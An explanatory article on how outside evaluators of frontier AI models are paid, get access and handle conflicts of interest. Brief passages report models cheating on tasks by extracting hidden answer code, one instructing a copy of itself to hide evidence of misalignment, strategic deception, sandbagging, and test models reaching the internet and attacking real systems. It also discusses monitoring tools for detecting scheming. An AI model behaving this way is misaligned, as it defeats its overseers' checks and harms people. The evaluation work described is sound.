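# Paid and unpaid evaluations of frontier AI models by outside testers

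## What counts as a paid, an unpaid and a contracted evaluation

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, called developers, test them for dangerous abilities before release. Since GPT-4 in 2023, some developers have also let outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test their models. These evaluators look for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for signs that a model deceives people or escapes their control.

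*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It defines an evaluation as measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, a verification as confirming a particular claim, and an audit as doing both with deep, secure access to information the developer keeps private. Few outside tests are audits in this sense, because most third-party assessments, according to the paper, rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

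Some evaluators run tests of their own design, while others check tests that the developer has already run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case of checking. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results, and it changed the procedure after their comments. Outside experts can also design tests for the developer's internal teams, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, calls supplementation and which is closer to consulting than to checking a safety claim.

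### Why evaluators need the developer's cooperation

Anyone can test a released chatbot, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release or one that only the developer's staff use. Public products may also hide the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI gave several evaluators direct access to this text because some misbehaviour, such as deliberate underperformance on a test, might be visible only there.

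METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, had access of this kind when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. In some, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR could not have learned this from the public product.

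The same evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's judgement. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often; on one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers who cannot rerun such a test have to trust the evaluator's choices, so they have reason to ask who pays the evaluator and who approves what it publishes.

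METR added that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because answering that requires deep access to internal systems. Embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the developer, provide some of that access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is to place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

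Developers summarise outside tests in a system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which they publish with a model to describe its tests and risks. Evaluators may also publish their own reports, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes they write private reports first. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

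### Fee, agreement and access

People who call an evaluation "paid" or "independent" often conflate three things: whether one party pays the other, whether the parties have a written agreement, and who supplies the model access and computing power.

An evaluation is paid if the developer gives the evaluator a fee for it, and unpaid if the evaluator takes no money from the developer. A fee is non-contingent if the amount does not depend on what the evaluator finds. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on results. Apollo Research generally asks developers for fair market value and states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it turns down contingent work.

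An evaluation agreement is the set of written terms on access, confidentiality, timing and publication. It can exist with or without a fee. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and reports that some decline it. Declining the money does not release an assessor from the paperwork: assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. (Ordinary terms of use, which every customer of an AI service accepts, are not an evaluation agreement.)

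METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was unpaid but done under contract. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and it reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

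Outsiders can seldom check such terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the terms of the agreement are confidential. A reader may therefore know that an evaluator had special access but not whether it received a fee.

In-kind support is computing power, devices, workspace or free tokens that a developer gives an evaluator instead of money. Tokens are the small units of text that developers use to measure and bill for the use of a model. In-kind support differs from access because an evaluator with a good budget can buy its own computing power and pay for a public product, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

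METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, all unpaid. METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, are labeled "No company involvement"; METR tested those models after their release and did not need permission.

Paid work varies in the same way. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports tests that Google commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, whose testers used the public Gemini app. Other paid evaluators see models before release. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges for-profit developers market rates where practical. In *We are committed to transparency*, it explains that non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing things such as its results on pre-release models.

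| Fee | Evaluation agreement | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Released models only | METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 |
| No | Yes | Non-public model versions, raw chain of thought, internal information | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 |
| Yes | Yes | Public product only | Epoch AI's evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for Google |
| Yes | Yes | Pre-release models | FAR.AI's consulting work for developers |
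| Yes | No | Any | No known example |
| No | No | Unreleased models | No known example |

The last two rows are empty because a developer that pays for an evaluation will want to agree on what it is buying, and one that shows an unreleased model to outsiders will want them to promise secrecy.

The two middle cases run against the usual assumption that payment reduces a tester's independence. Google commissioned Epoch AI's evaluation, but Epoch AI says it kept editorial control over the published report, including its conclusions. Epoch AI reported that the model achieved a record score on a hard mathematics benchmark and that it cited sources that did not exist. METR took no fee from OpenAI but needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Much of the difference comes from access, since Epoch AI's testers saw only what an app subscriber could see and so had few secrets to protect.

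### Hard cases

Free tokens are the most common difficulty in classifying evaluations. METR writes on its "About" page that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Those tokens are in-kind support, and METR's evaluations remain unpaid. OpenAI, however, counts credits for the use of its models as a form of compensation, alongside direct payment. Both views have some merit. The evaluator is no richer for tokens used up in a test, but tokens that staff use for their other research work much like a grant, because the evaluator would otherwise have to buy the same computing with donors' money. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, named free model access as an example of the group's "conflicting incentives" in an earlier appeal for donations. The fairest description of such an evaluation is "unpaid, with in-kind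 support", along with the value of the support if a figure is available.

A developer may also pay an evaluator for something other than an evaluation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. For OpenAI, it instead lists the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and later a data audit of that benchmark and a verifier for a related set of open problems. If Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model without a commission, that test is unpaid, even though OpenAI is a client. A fair objection to this classification is that the hope of another contract might influence an evaluator as much as a fee would.

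Evaluators have answered the objection in different ways. Apollo Research accepts payment for evaluations but refuses other funding, such as grants and investments, from the same companies. FAR.AI limits its revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual total, regardless of the kind of work. A cap addresses financial dependence more directly, because an evaluator can come to rely on a large consulting contract however the payment is labelled.

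FrontierMath is also a case of a developer paying for a benchmark but not for the tests that people run with it. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them, but Epoch AI remains free to run any model on them and publish the scores, as it explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A test that Epoch AI runs with those questions on its own initiative is therefore unpaid, even when the model is OpenAI's. The argument is mostly about access, because OpenAI can see most of the problems and their solutions, whereas most other developers can see only twelve public samples. That could make a comparison between models unfair even if nobody paid for a score. Google's commissioned test of Deep Think also used this benchmark, so two competing developers paid for work behind a single published result, OpenAI for the questions and Google for the test.

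Donations from a developer's employees do not make an evaluation paid, because the money belongs to private individuals, buys no evaluation and gives the employer no rights over the work. When Barnes wrote her appeal, METR was willing to accept such donations, except from senior decision-makers at the companies, provided that employees' donations stayed below half of its funding. METR can no longer accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

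The reason for the stricter rule is that an employee who owns shares in a developer gains when its models sell well, so an evaluator with many such donors could come to depend on the developer's success without ever taking its money directly. The words "at the direction of" also cover gifts that an employee makes through someone else. FAR.AI similarly counts money from charitable entities acting on a developer's behalf towards its 10% cap.

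## Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that test frontier models, have never charged a developer for an evaluation. METR turns down developers' money, while Transluce would accept a fee. Government institutes can also test models without charging, because taxpayers fund them.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR refuses fees and grants from developers, as well as donations that developers' employees make or direct. It does accept free tokens and model access, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided.

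Nearly all of METR's income comes from donors. Its first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Later supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as that of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute as a funder. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, under a contract that METR describes as a small part of its income. METR does not sell its expertise to the companies it tests.

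In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main workstreams (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026, which makes a fundraising target of roughly $15 million. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

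The value of the free tokens is harder to establish. Gyges thinks they would sell for many millions of dollars if METR could resell them, but METR has no plan to do so. A better measure is what METR would have spent on tokens if it had to pay full price, which could be much less if it would have run fewer experiments.

### How METR's rules became stricter

METR once kept donations from developers' employees below half of its funding and now refuses them, but it has not become stricter about tokens from developers. In *Why donate?*, METR explains that it keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy by relying on a wide range of independent donors. That would have been hard to claim if half its budget had come from people who work for the companies it evaluates.

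As METR words it, the ban applies to employees, so a former employee who kept shares in a developer could apparently still donate, as could an outside investor in the same company.

When Barnes wrote her appeal for donations, several developers were already giving METR free, ongoing access for research, even when it was not evaluating a particular model. Its access has grown since. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

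Refusing money from companies doesn't address the personal ties of an evaluator's staff, so METR has a separate conflict of interest policy for these. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's central test. METR's staff are to list every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would trust the assessment materially less. METR tries to mitigate the conflicts it finds and says it will disclose the rest in its reports.

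This test is demanding because a conflict of interest can fail it even if it changed no finding. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react.

Some of the resulting disclosures are frank. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. An older METR page, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists Karnofsky as an unpaid adviser and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving. Gyges reports that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

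### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from developers and their employees, including in exchange for evaluations. However, it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI. If it does a paid evaluation, it will disclose that the evaluation was paid and require the developer to do the same, even when the developer is using the result to satisfy a regulator.

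Transluce also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025 it received nothing from the companies, but unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. METR would now have to refuse all of these donations, though its earlier rule might have allowed them.

| Source of support | METR | Transluce |
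|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None accepted | Allowed with disclosure; none by November 2026 |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refused | Accepted; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Free tokens or computing power | Accepted | Accepted, with disclosure in the research that uses them |

Donations like these could bias an evaluator for or against a developer. Someone who owns Anthropic shares might benefit from a gentle report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI. Transluce's policy covers both cases. When Transluce publishes findings on a system, it discloses whether it has received funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

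The percentages may understate the connection to developers, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. A donor who resigned a month earlier and kept their shares would not be counted.

Under its policy, Transluce also refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and the organisation itself holds no equity in developers. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, cannot help evaluate that developer's systems. The rule covers interests held through a spouse or dependent, and applies to board members and contractors as well as employees.

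### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded government bodies. Neither is known to charge developers for testing a model. Unlike METR, they do not need donations to replace those fees.

UK AISI argues in its Frontier AI Trends Report that third-party evaluations, by governments or others, often draw legitimacy from independence and an absence of conflicts of interest. That independence includes choosing which risks to test for. A paying customer can decide which tests to buy, so an accurate report may still leave out the most worrying risk. An institute with its own budget can choose the risks itself, although it still needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

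Public funding brings other interests, since a government may want a developer to invest in the country or may use the developer's models itself. The institute also sees evaluators as partners who help developers improve their systems, which is easier when the two sides get along.

### The case for refusing fees

One argument for refusing payment is that a fee, even one that does not depend on the findings, gives the evaluator a stake in the developer's goodwill. Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one as a client will have trouble finding another.

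Critics reply that an evaluator that needs access has a similar stake. Gyges writes that METR's staff must know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". This is a good objection, and METR's refusal of fees does not answer it. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could still pay its staff from donations and test released models, whereas an evaluator that relies on fees might have to lay people off if a developer stopped paying. But METR would lose access to internal systems, on which its risk assessments depend heavily, so the pressure to keep access may be as strong as the pressure to keep fees.

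Free tokens are a more awkward case for METR because the stake is partly financial. METR could reduce the problem by paying for the tokens it uses in general research and accepting free ones only to evaluate the developer that supplies them.

Another argument for refusing the money is that a stake in the developer's goodwill can bias findings, or appear to. The appearance matters even if the evaluator has been scrupulous, because an outsider usually cannot tell a fair favourable report from a biased one.

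Donors, though, can raise the same suspicion. Some have strong views about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Many people in the movement regard advanced AI as a grave danger, and an evaluator that depended on such donors might be tempted to exaggerate risks. Other donors own parts of the companies under test, and an evaluator that depended on them might be tempted to understate risks.

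Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with ownership. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks readers how they would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. The Next Web, a technology news site, also notes that safety philanthropy draws on wealth from the same few AI companies, through their founders, employees or corporate budgets.

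Gyges applies this to METR's RAND grant. He writes that Coefficient Giving funded the RAND programme and that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. He suspects everyone understood the money would reach METR, but concedes he can't prove it. Even if he is right about the source, the investors may have had no say in METR's findings. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to point out that some of these investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, in which case they would not profit personally from a lenient report.

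The objection does expose an oddity in METR's rule, which, taken literally, stops a junior engineer at Anthropic from giving $100 but would let a major Anthropic investor give millions through a foundation. METR's range of donors offers some protection, since an evaluator with many supporters can survive losing one. The degree of protection depends on the size of the largest gifts, and METR's list of funders doesn't include amounts. A fee can at least be disclosed in a sentence, while a reader may need days to trace a donor's investments through two or three charities.

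The last step in the argument is that an evaluator judging a company's safety claims should neither have a financial stake nor appear to have one. METR explained in Barnes's appeal that its work needs such a strict standard because part of its role is to assess developers' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on details of training and of the measures meant to reduce risk. Other researchers can't check a judgement about confidential training methods the way they could check a score on a public benchmark.

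Much of the field accepts a weaker standard than refusing all payment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside developers accept no payment contingent on their findings and have no other significant commercial business with those companies. It would allow an ordinary fee for the evaluation itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) takes a similar view, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. An evaluator with many sources of income could charge a modest fee without becoming dependent. The disagreement is therefore about whether a small, disclosed fee damages trust enough that evaluators should refuse it.

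The case for refusing developers' money has to be weighed against what that money could buy, which is mostly staff. METR needs researchers who can follow developers' safety arguments, and those researchers could work for the developers instead. In the appeal, Barnes described team growth as the main constraint on METR's work and said fundraising limited recruitment while pay at AI companies was "skyrocketing". Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and Anthropic's in the thousands, and argues that a group that small could not even record what Anthropic is doing. Apollo Research, which charges for its work, says evaluators should be fairly compensated.

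METR has narrowed part of the pay gap. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but base salary leaves out equity, and shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than the salary. Charging fees might pay for a larger team, but it would not necessarily close that gap, because a nonprofit cannot offer shares in itself. Evaluators that charge fees also don't necessarily see them as a replacement for gifts. FAR.AI, for example, writes in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropic funding for its continued independence.

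Evaluators and developers also compete for the same researchers, which creates conflicts that no rule about fees can prevent. Tom Cunningham, an economist, joined METR after working at OpenAI and later contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the report's conflict checklist. The checklist comes from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, and asks only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman also cites METR's disclosure that someone evaluating Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, a case in which METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

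Scientific journals deal with this by also asking about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR could adopt the same period for disclosure with little difficulty. Barring recent employees from evaluating their old companies would have a bigger drawback, because they are often the people who best understand how those companies train and monitor their models.

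## Evaluators that charge the developers they test

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what their developers intended. It thinks developers should pay for the evaluations they ask for. Under its November 2025 policy, it asks for fair market value "until the ecosystem has reached an ideal state" in which other arrangements may be promising.

### Apollo's four rules

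Apollo charges fees and has four rules on conflicts of interest. One bans contingent fees, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a reassuring report or withhold payment after an alarming one, but it can still hire a different evaluator next time.

Repeat business could matter a great deal to Apollo Research. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 system-card evaluations between August 2024 and October 2026, 13 of them for OpenAI. Apollo doesn't say which ones it charged for, but if it charged for most of them, it has a financial reason to keep OpenAI as a customer. Apollo also urges developers to let outsiders assess their training runs, including intermediate versions of a model, and intends to carry out such assessments itself. Charging a fixed fee for each job would not remove its incentive to win more work.

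Some of Apollo's conduct seems inconsistent with a fear of losing clients. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still gave Apollo two later models to test, and Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of the second, Claude Opus 4.6. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has also complained publicly that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's current pilot inside the company. An evaluator can evidently be blunt and keep its access, but outsiders can't tell from these cases how often Apollo has held back criticism.

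Apollo's policy bars it from taking other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without this rule, a developer could pay a modest fee and make a large donation a month later, or buy shares and gain influence over how Apollo is run. A developer could still overpay for an evaluation, which would have the same effect as a grant. Few outsiders could spot this, because so few organisations sell scheming evaluations that "fair market value" is hard to check. The rule also does not mention selling products to developers, which Apollo had not yet announced when it published the policy.

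Apollo's staff must stay out of evaluations of any developer in which they have a financial interest. As worded, the rule would apparently let a researcher who owned OpenAI shares test Anthropic's models, although a harsh report on a competitor might help OpenAI. Recusal also can't resolve a conflict that all staff share. If a client provides much of Apollo's income, every employee has some interest in keeping that client.

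Finally, Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research. This gives it grounds to reject a contract that would let a developer publish only the favorable parts of a report. But misrepresentation is most likely after the testing, when the developer writes its system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that it publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator but has the final say over what goes into system cards (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). By the time a developer writes the card, Apollo has already done the work, so it can only object, as publicly as its contract allows, or refuse the next job.

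### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research was charging developers while it was still a nonprofit. Its *18-month update* (2024) describes income from foundations and other donors, and from commercial contracts with governments and frontier AI companies. Apollo's leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising, and they wanted money to hire more people and pay "less uncompetitive salaries". They were still looking for donors who would commit to regular seven-figure donations.

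In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. One reason it gave was that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand at scale. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. Philanthropy will continue to fund some of its governance work and research.

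The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first sale of shares to outside investors. Other investors include Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo names no frontier developer among its investors, consistent with its rule against taking investment from companies it evaluates. It does not say whether any of these investors also own shares in developers. Even if none do, they presumably want Apollo's revenue to grow, and developers are obvious customers.

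To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors independent of the company and its funders. These "mission directors" may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The other two directors could presumably outvote him, since Apollo has not described a veto.

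The mission is to reduce extreme risks from frontier AI, which overlaps with keeping evaluations independent but is broader. A mission director could sincerely believe that the best way to reduce those risks is to stay on good terms with a developer and keep access to its models.

### Selling products to the companies under test

Apollo now sells Watcher, a tool for controlling and monitoring AI coding agents. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one version blocks bad actions as they happen or redirects the agent, while another helps a company's security team analyse past failures. In January Apollo said it would first pursue companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and later a broader market. Its customers could include the developers it evaluates, although neither announcement names a customer.

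Accounting firms once had a similar arrangement. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. A firm that also sold consulting had more revenue to lose if it annoyed a client, and it could end up auditing systems it had helped design.

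Both problems could arise at Apollo. If OpenAI bought Apollo's Watcher for thousands of engineers, Apollo might risk losing a large subscription whenever it criticised an OpenAI model. And if OpenAI used Watcher on its own internal agents, Apollo would partly be reviewing its own product when it assessed whether OpenAI could catch a scheming agent. That would be awkward for work like Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which examines whether reasoning relevant to subverting controls would be detectable.

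Watcher could also bias Apollo in the other direction, toward alarming findings. Apollo sells it as protection against misbehaving agents, and evaluations that make customers worry about such agents help sell it. Accounting firms had less of this problem, because false accounts at one company led few others to buy bookkeeping.

On the other hand, selling Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on developers' fees if the customers are mostly banks, retailers and ordinary software companies. Apollo could largely avoid the conflict by not selling to developers it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets nearly the same condition, since it rules out other significant business with the developer.

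Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks that profitable work can also improve safety. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argues that almost every company will want to stop its agents from leaking secrets, and that better methods for catching such failures will also help catch more dangerous ones. He concedes that a company can get "pulled sideways" from the core problem towards short-term profit. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version replies that incentives change as an organisation grows, and that many successful startups end up in a different business from the one they planned.

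By May 2026, evaluations had become the second priority of Apollo's scheming research, behind studying how scheming arises, although Apollo still called evaluation campaigns central to the agenda. It gave a scientific reason for the change, saying that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

### FAR.AI's middle course

FAR.AI caps its combined revenue from all for-profit developers at 10% of its total revenue, so developer fees can be at most one-ninth of its revenue from other sources. Under this cap, an organisation with $9 million from other sources could accept $1 million from developers, and would have to raise another $9 million from other sources to accept a second million.

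Under the cap, FAR.AI could lose every developer as a client and still keep at least 90% of its revenue. But the cap also makes the amount of paid testing FAR.AI can do depend on how much money it gets from donors and other clients, so it wouldn't work well for an organisation that hopes to replace donations with fees. It also doesn't reduce FAR.AI's dependence on developers for access to their models.

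In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI promises to publish the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for for-profit developers, though it gives no figure there. It will also say in its publications whether paid consulting informed the research. This helps readers of those publications, but a confidential test that never leads to one might appear only as part of the revenue fraction.

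FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its rights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. It also refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models, so a developer that keeps FAR.AI's results on an unreleased model confidential can't prevent it from commenting on that model after release.

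### What OpenAI and commercial testers disclose

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, OpenAI said it had paid private consultants "in some instances". By November, it was offering compensation to every third-party assessor, saying the field needs to be well funded and sustainable.

Neither statement identifies who was paid. The survey answer lists the outside testers of OpenAI's o3 as METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes. METR takes no fees and the institutes are not known to charge, so Apollo and Pattern Labs are the most likely recipients, though this is an inference.

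The Institute asked whether developers commissioned tests from organisations with "no financial/governance ties" to them. OpenAI answered yes, then mentioned the payments. It evidently did not count a testing fee as a financial tie, though some readers would. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, declined to name the outside organisations, and xAI said it had commissioned no such testing before release.

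Pattern Labs, an Israeli company that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, has since renamed itself Irregular. It is far more openly commercial than Apollo or FAR.AI. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said it already had millions of dollars in annual revenue. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that Irregular has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

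Irregular is less open about individual evaluations. In its account of testing GPT-5, Irregular writes that "OpenAI asked us" to evaluate the model's offensive cyber skills, and it doesn't mention payment. Readers who know Irregular's business would probably assume OpenAI paid, but those who came to the account from OpenAI's system card would have no way to tell. Neither group could work out how much of Irregular's revenue comes from OpenAI.

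In the summer of 2026, Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which explains how models in some of its tests reached the internet and attacked real systems. Irregular calls the developers involved its "customers" and says it timed the report to follow their public comments. Security companies often coordinate disclosures, and Irregular says the problem had already been fixed by then. Letting customers speak first is normal for a contractor, but less comfortable when the public relies on the contractor's tests.

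### The case for charging

The simplest argument for charging is that evaluation is skilled work and developers can afford it. FAR.AI says it charges partly to avoid subsidising private companies. If a charity tests an unreleased model for free, its donors in effect pay for part of the developer's product testing.

The reply is that someone other than the developer can pay the staff, and that the public also benefits from the test. This reply is strongest when the evaluator publishes its findings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts credits for using their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an unpaid test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which Google never saw the questions. AVERI and its partners published the method,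 which other evaluators can now use. The donors may have been happy to pay for that, but only Google received the results for Gemini, and it got them for free.

Advocates of fees also argue that donations don't grow with the amount of work. Apollo lists three system-card evaluations in 2024, seven in 2025 and eight in 2026 as of mid-October. If developers pay, each extra test brings in a fee, whereas an evaluator that relies on donations has to find more donors. Fees can also pay for staff and equipment that must be ready at short notice. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an assessment that involves thousands of simulations or more.

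But fees fund the tests developers want, which may not be the ones the public most needs. Apollo raises a similar problem with its own proposal to assess training runs. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo doubts that it could sell these assessments to developers as help with debugging. Developers already investigate the failures that bother them, and their engineers are better placed to do so, but they have the least reason to examine the cases where an outsider would be most useful. An evaluator funded only by fees would be short of money for those cases, which may be why Apollo and FAR.AI still rely on philanthropy.

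Another argument for charging developers is that companies already pay the accountants who audit them, and Apollo wants to model evaluation on larger, well-established industries. The law is moving that way in Illinois, where large frontier developers will have to commission independent audits from 2028, and will presumably pay for them.

Accounting is an awkward precedent, though, because auditors who charge the companies they audit work under rules that AI evaluators mostly lack. In the United States, a public company must have an audit even if it expects a bad result, the auditor must follow professional standards, and a regulator inspects the auditor's work. Congress required those inspections after Enron because it decided that the profession could not be left to regulate itself. A frontier developer can choose whether to commission a voluntary evaluation and can set most of the terms.

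Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, cites financial auditing as a warning. He fears that AI auditors will gradually come to take money from the companies they audit while the field's standards stay weak. He has suggested that the industry could pool its funding, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. Under the second arrangement, a developer would still pay, but another body would assign the evaluator, so the evaluator would not lose its next job by writing a critical report.

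This would meet most of Apollo's demand for fair pay, and Apollo anticipates in its policy that other mechanisms might replace direct fees. The main obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. If only two or three groups can test a model for scheming, the assigning body will have few evaluators to choose from. A developer could also still hinder a group it disliked by giving it less time or access.

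## How a fee or a need for access could bias a finding

Four main sources of bias could lead an evaluation to understate a risk, and only some of them involve money. They are a fee that depends on the result, the hope of repeat business, the developer's choice of evaluator, and an unconscious tendency to favour a partner. A rule that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

### Four routes to bias

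A contingent fee rewards the evaluator for reaching a particular result. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out both payment and any "other reward" that depends on the result, which would presumably cover a promise of access to the next model. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) would also ban extra pay for finding more failures, which would reward exaggeration. They would pay evaluators at agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or submitting the final assessment, if the evaluator had followed its approved plan.

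The hope of repeat business can bias a finding even if the fee is fixed, because a gentler report may make the next contract more likely. An unpaid evaluator's hope of repeat access can have the same effect, and neither requires a threat from the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could lead them to lose access to future models.

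The developer chooses which evaluators to hire or give access to, and this selection can bias what the public reads even if no evaluator changes what it writes.

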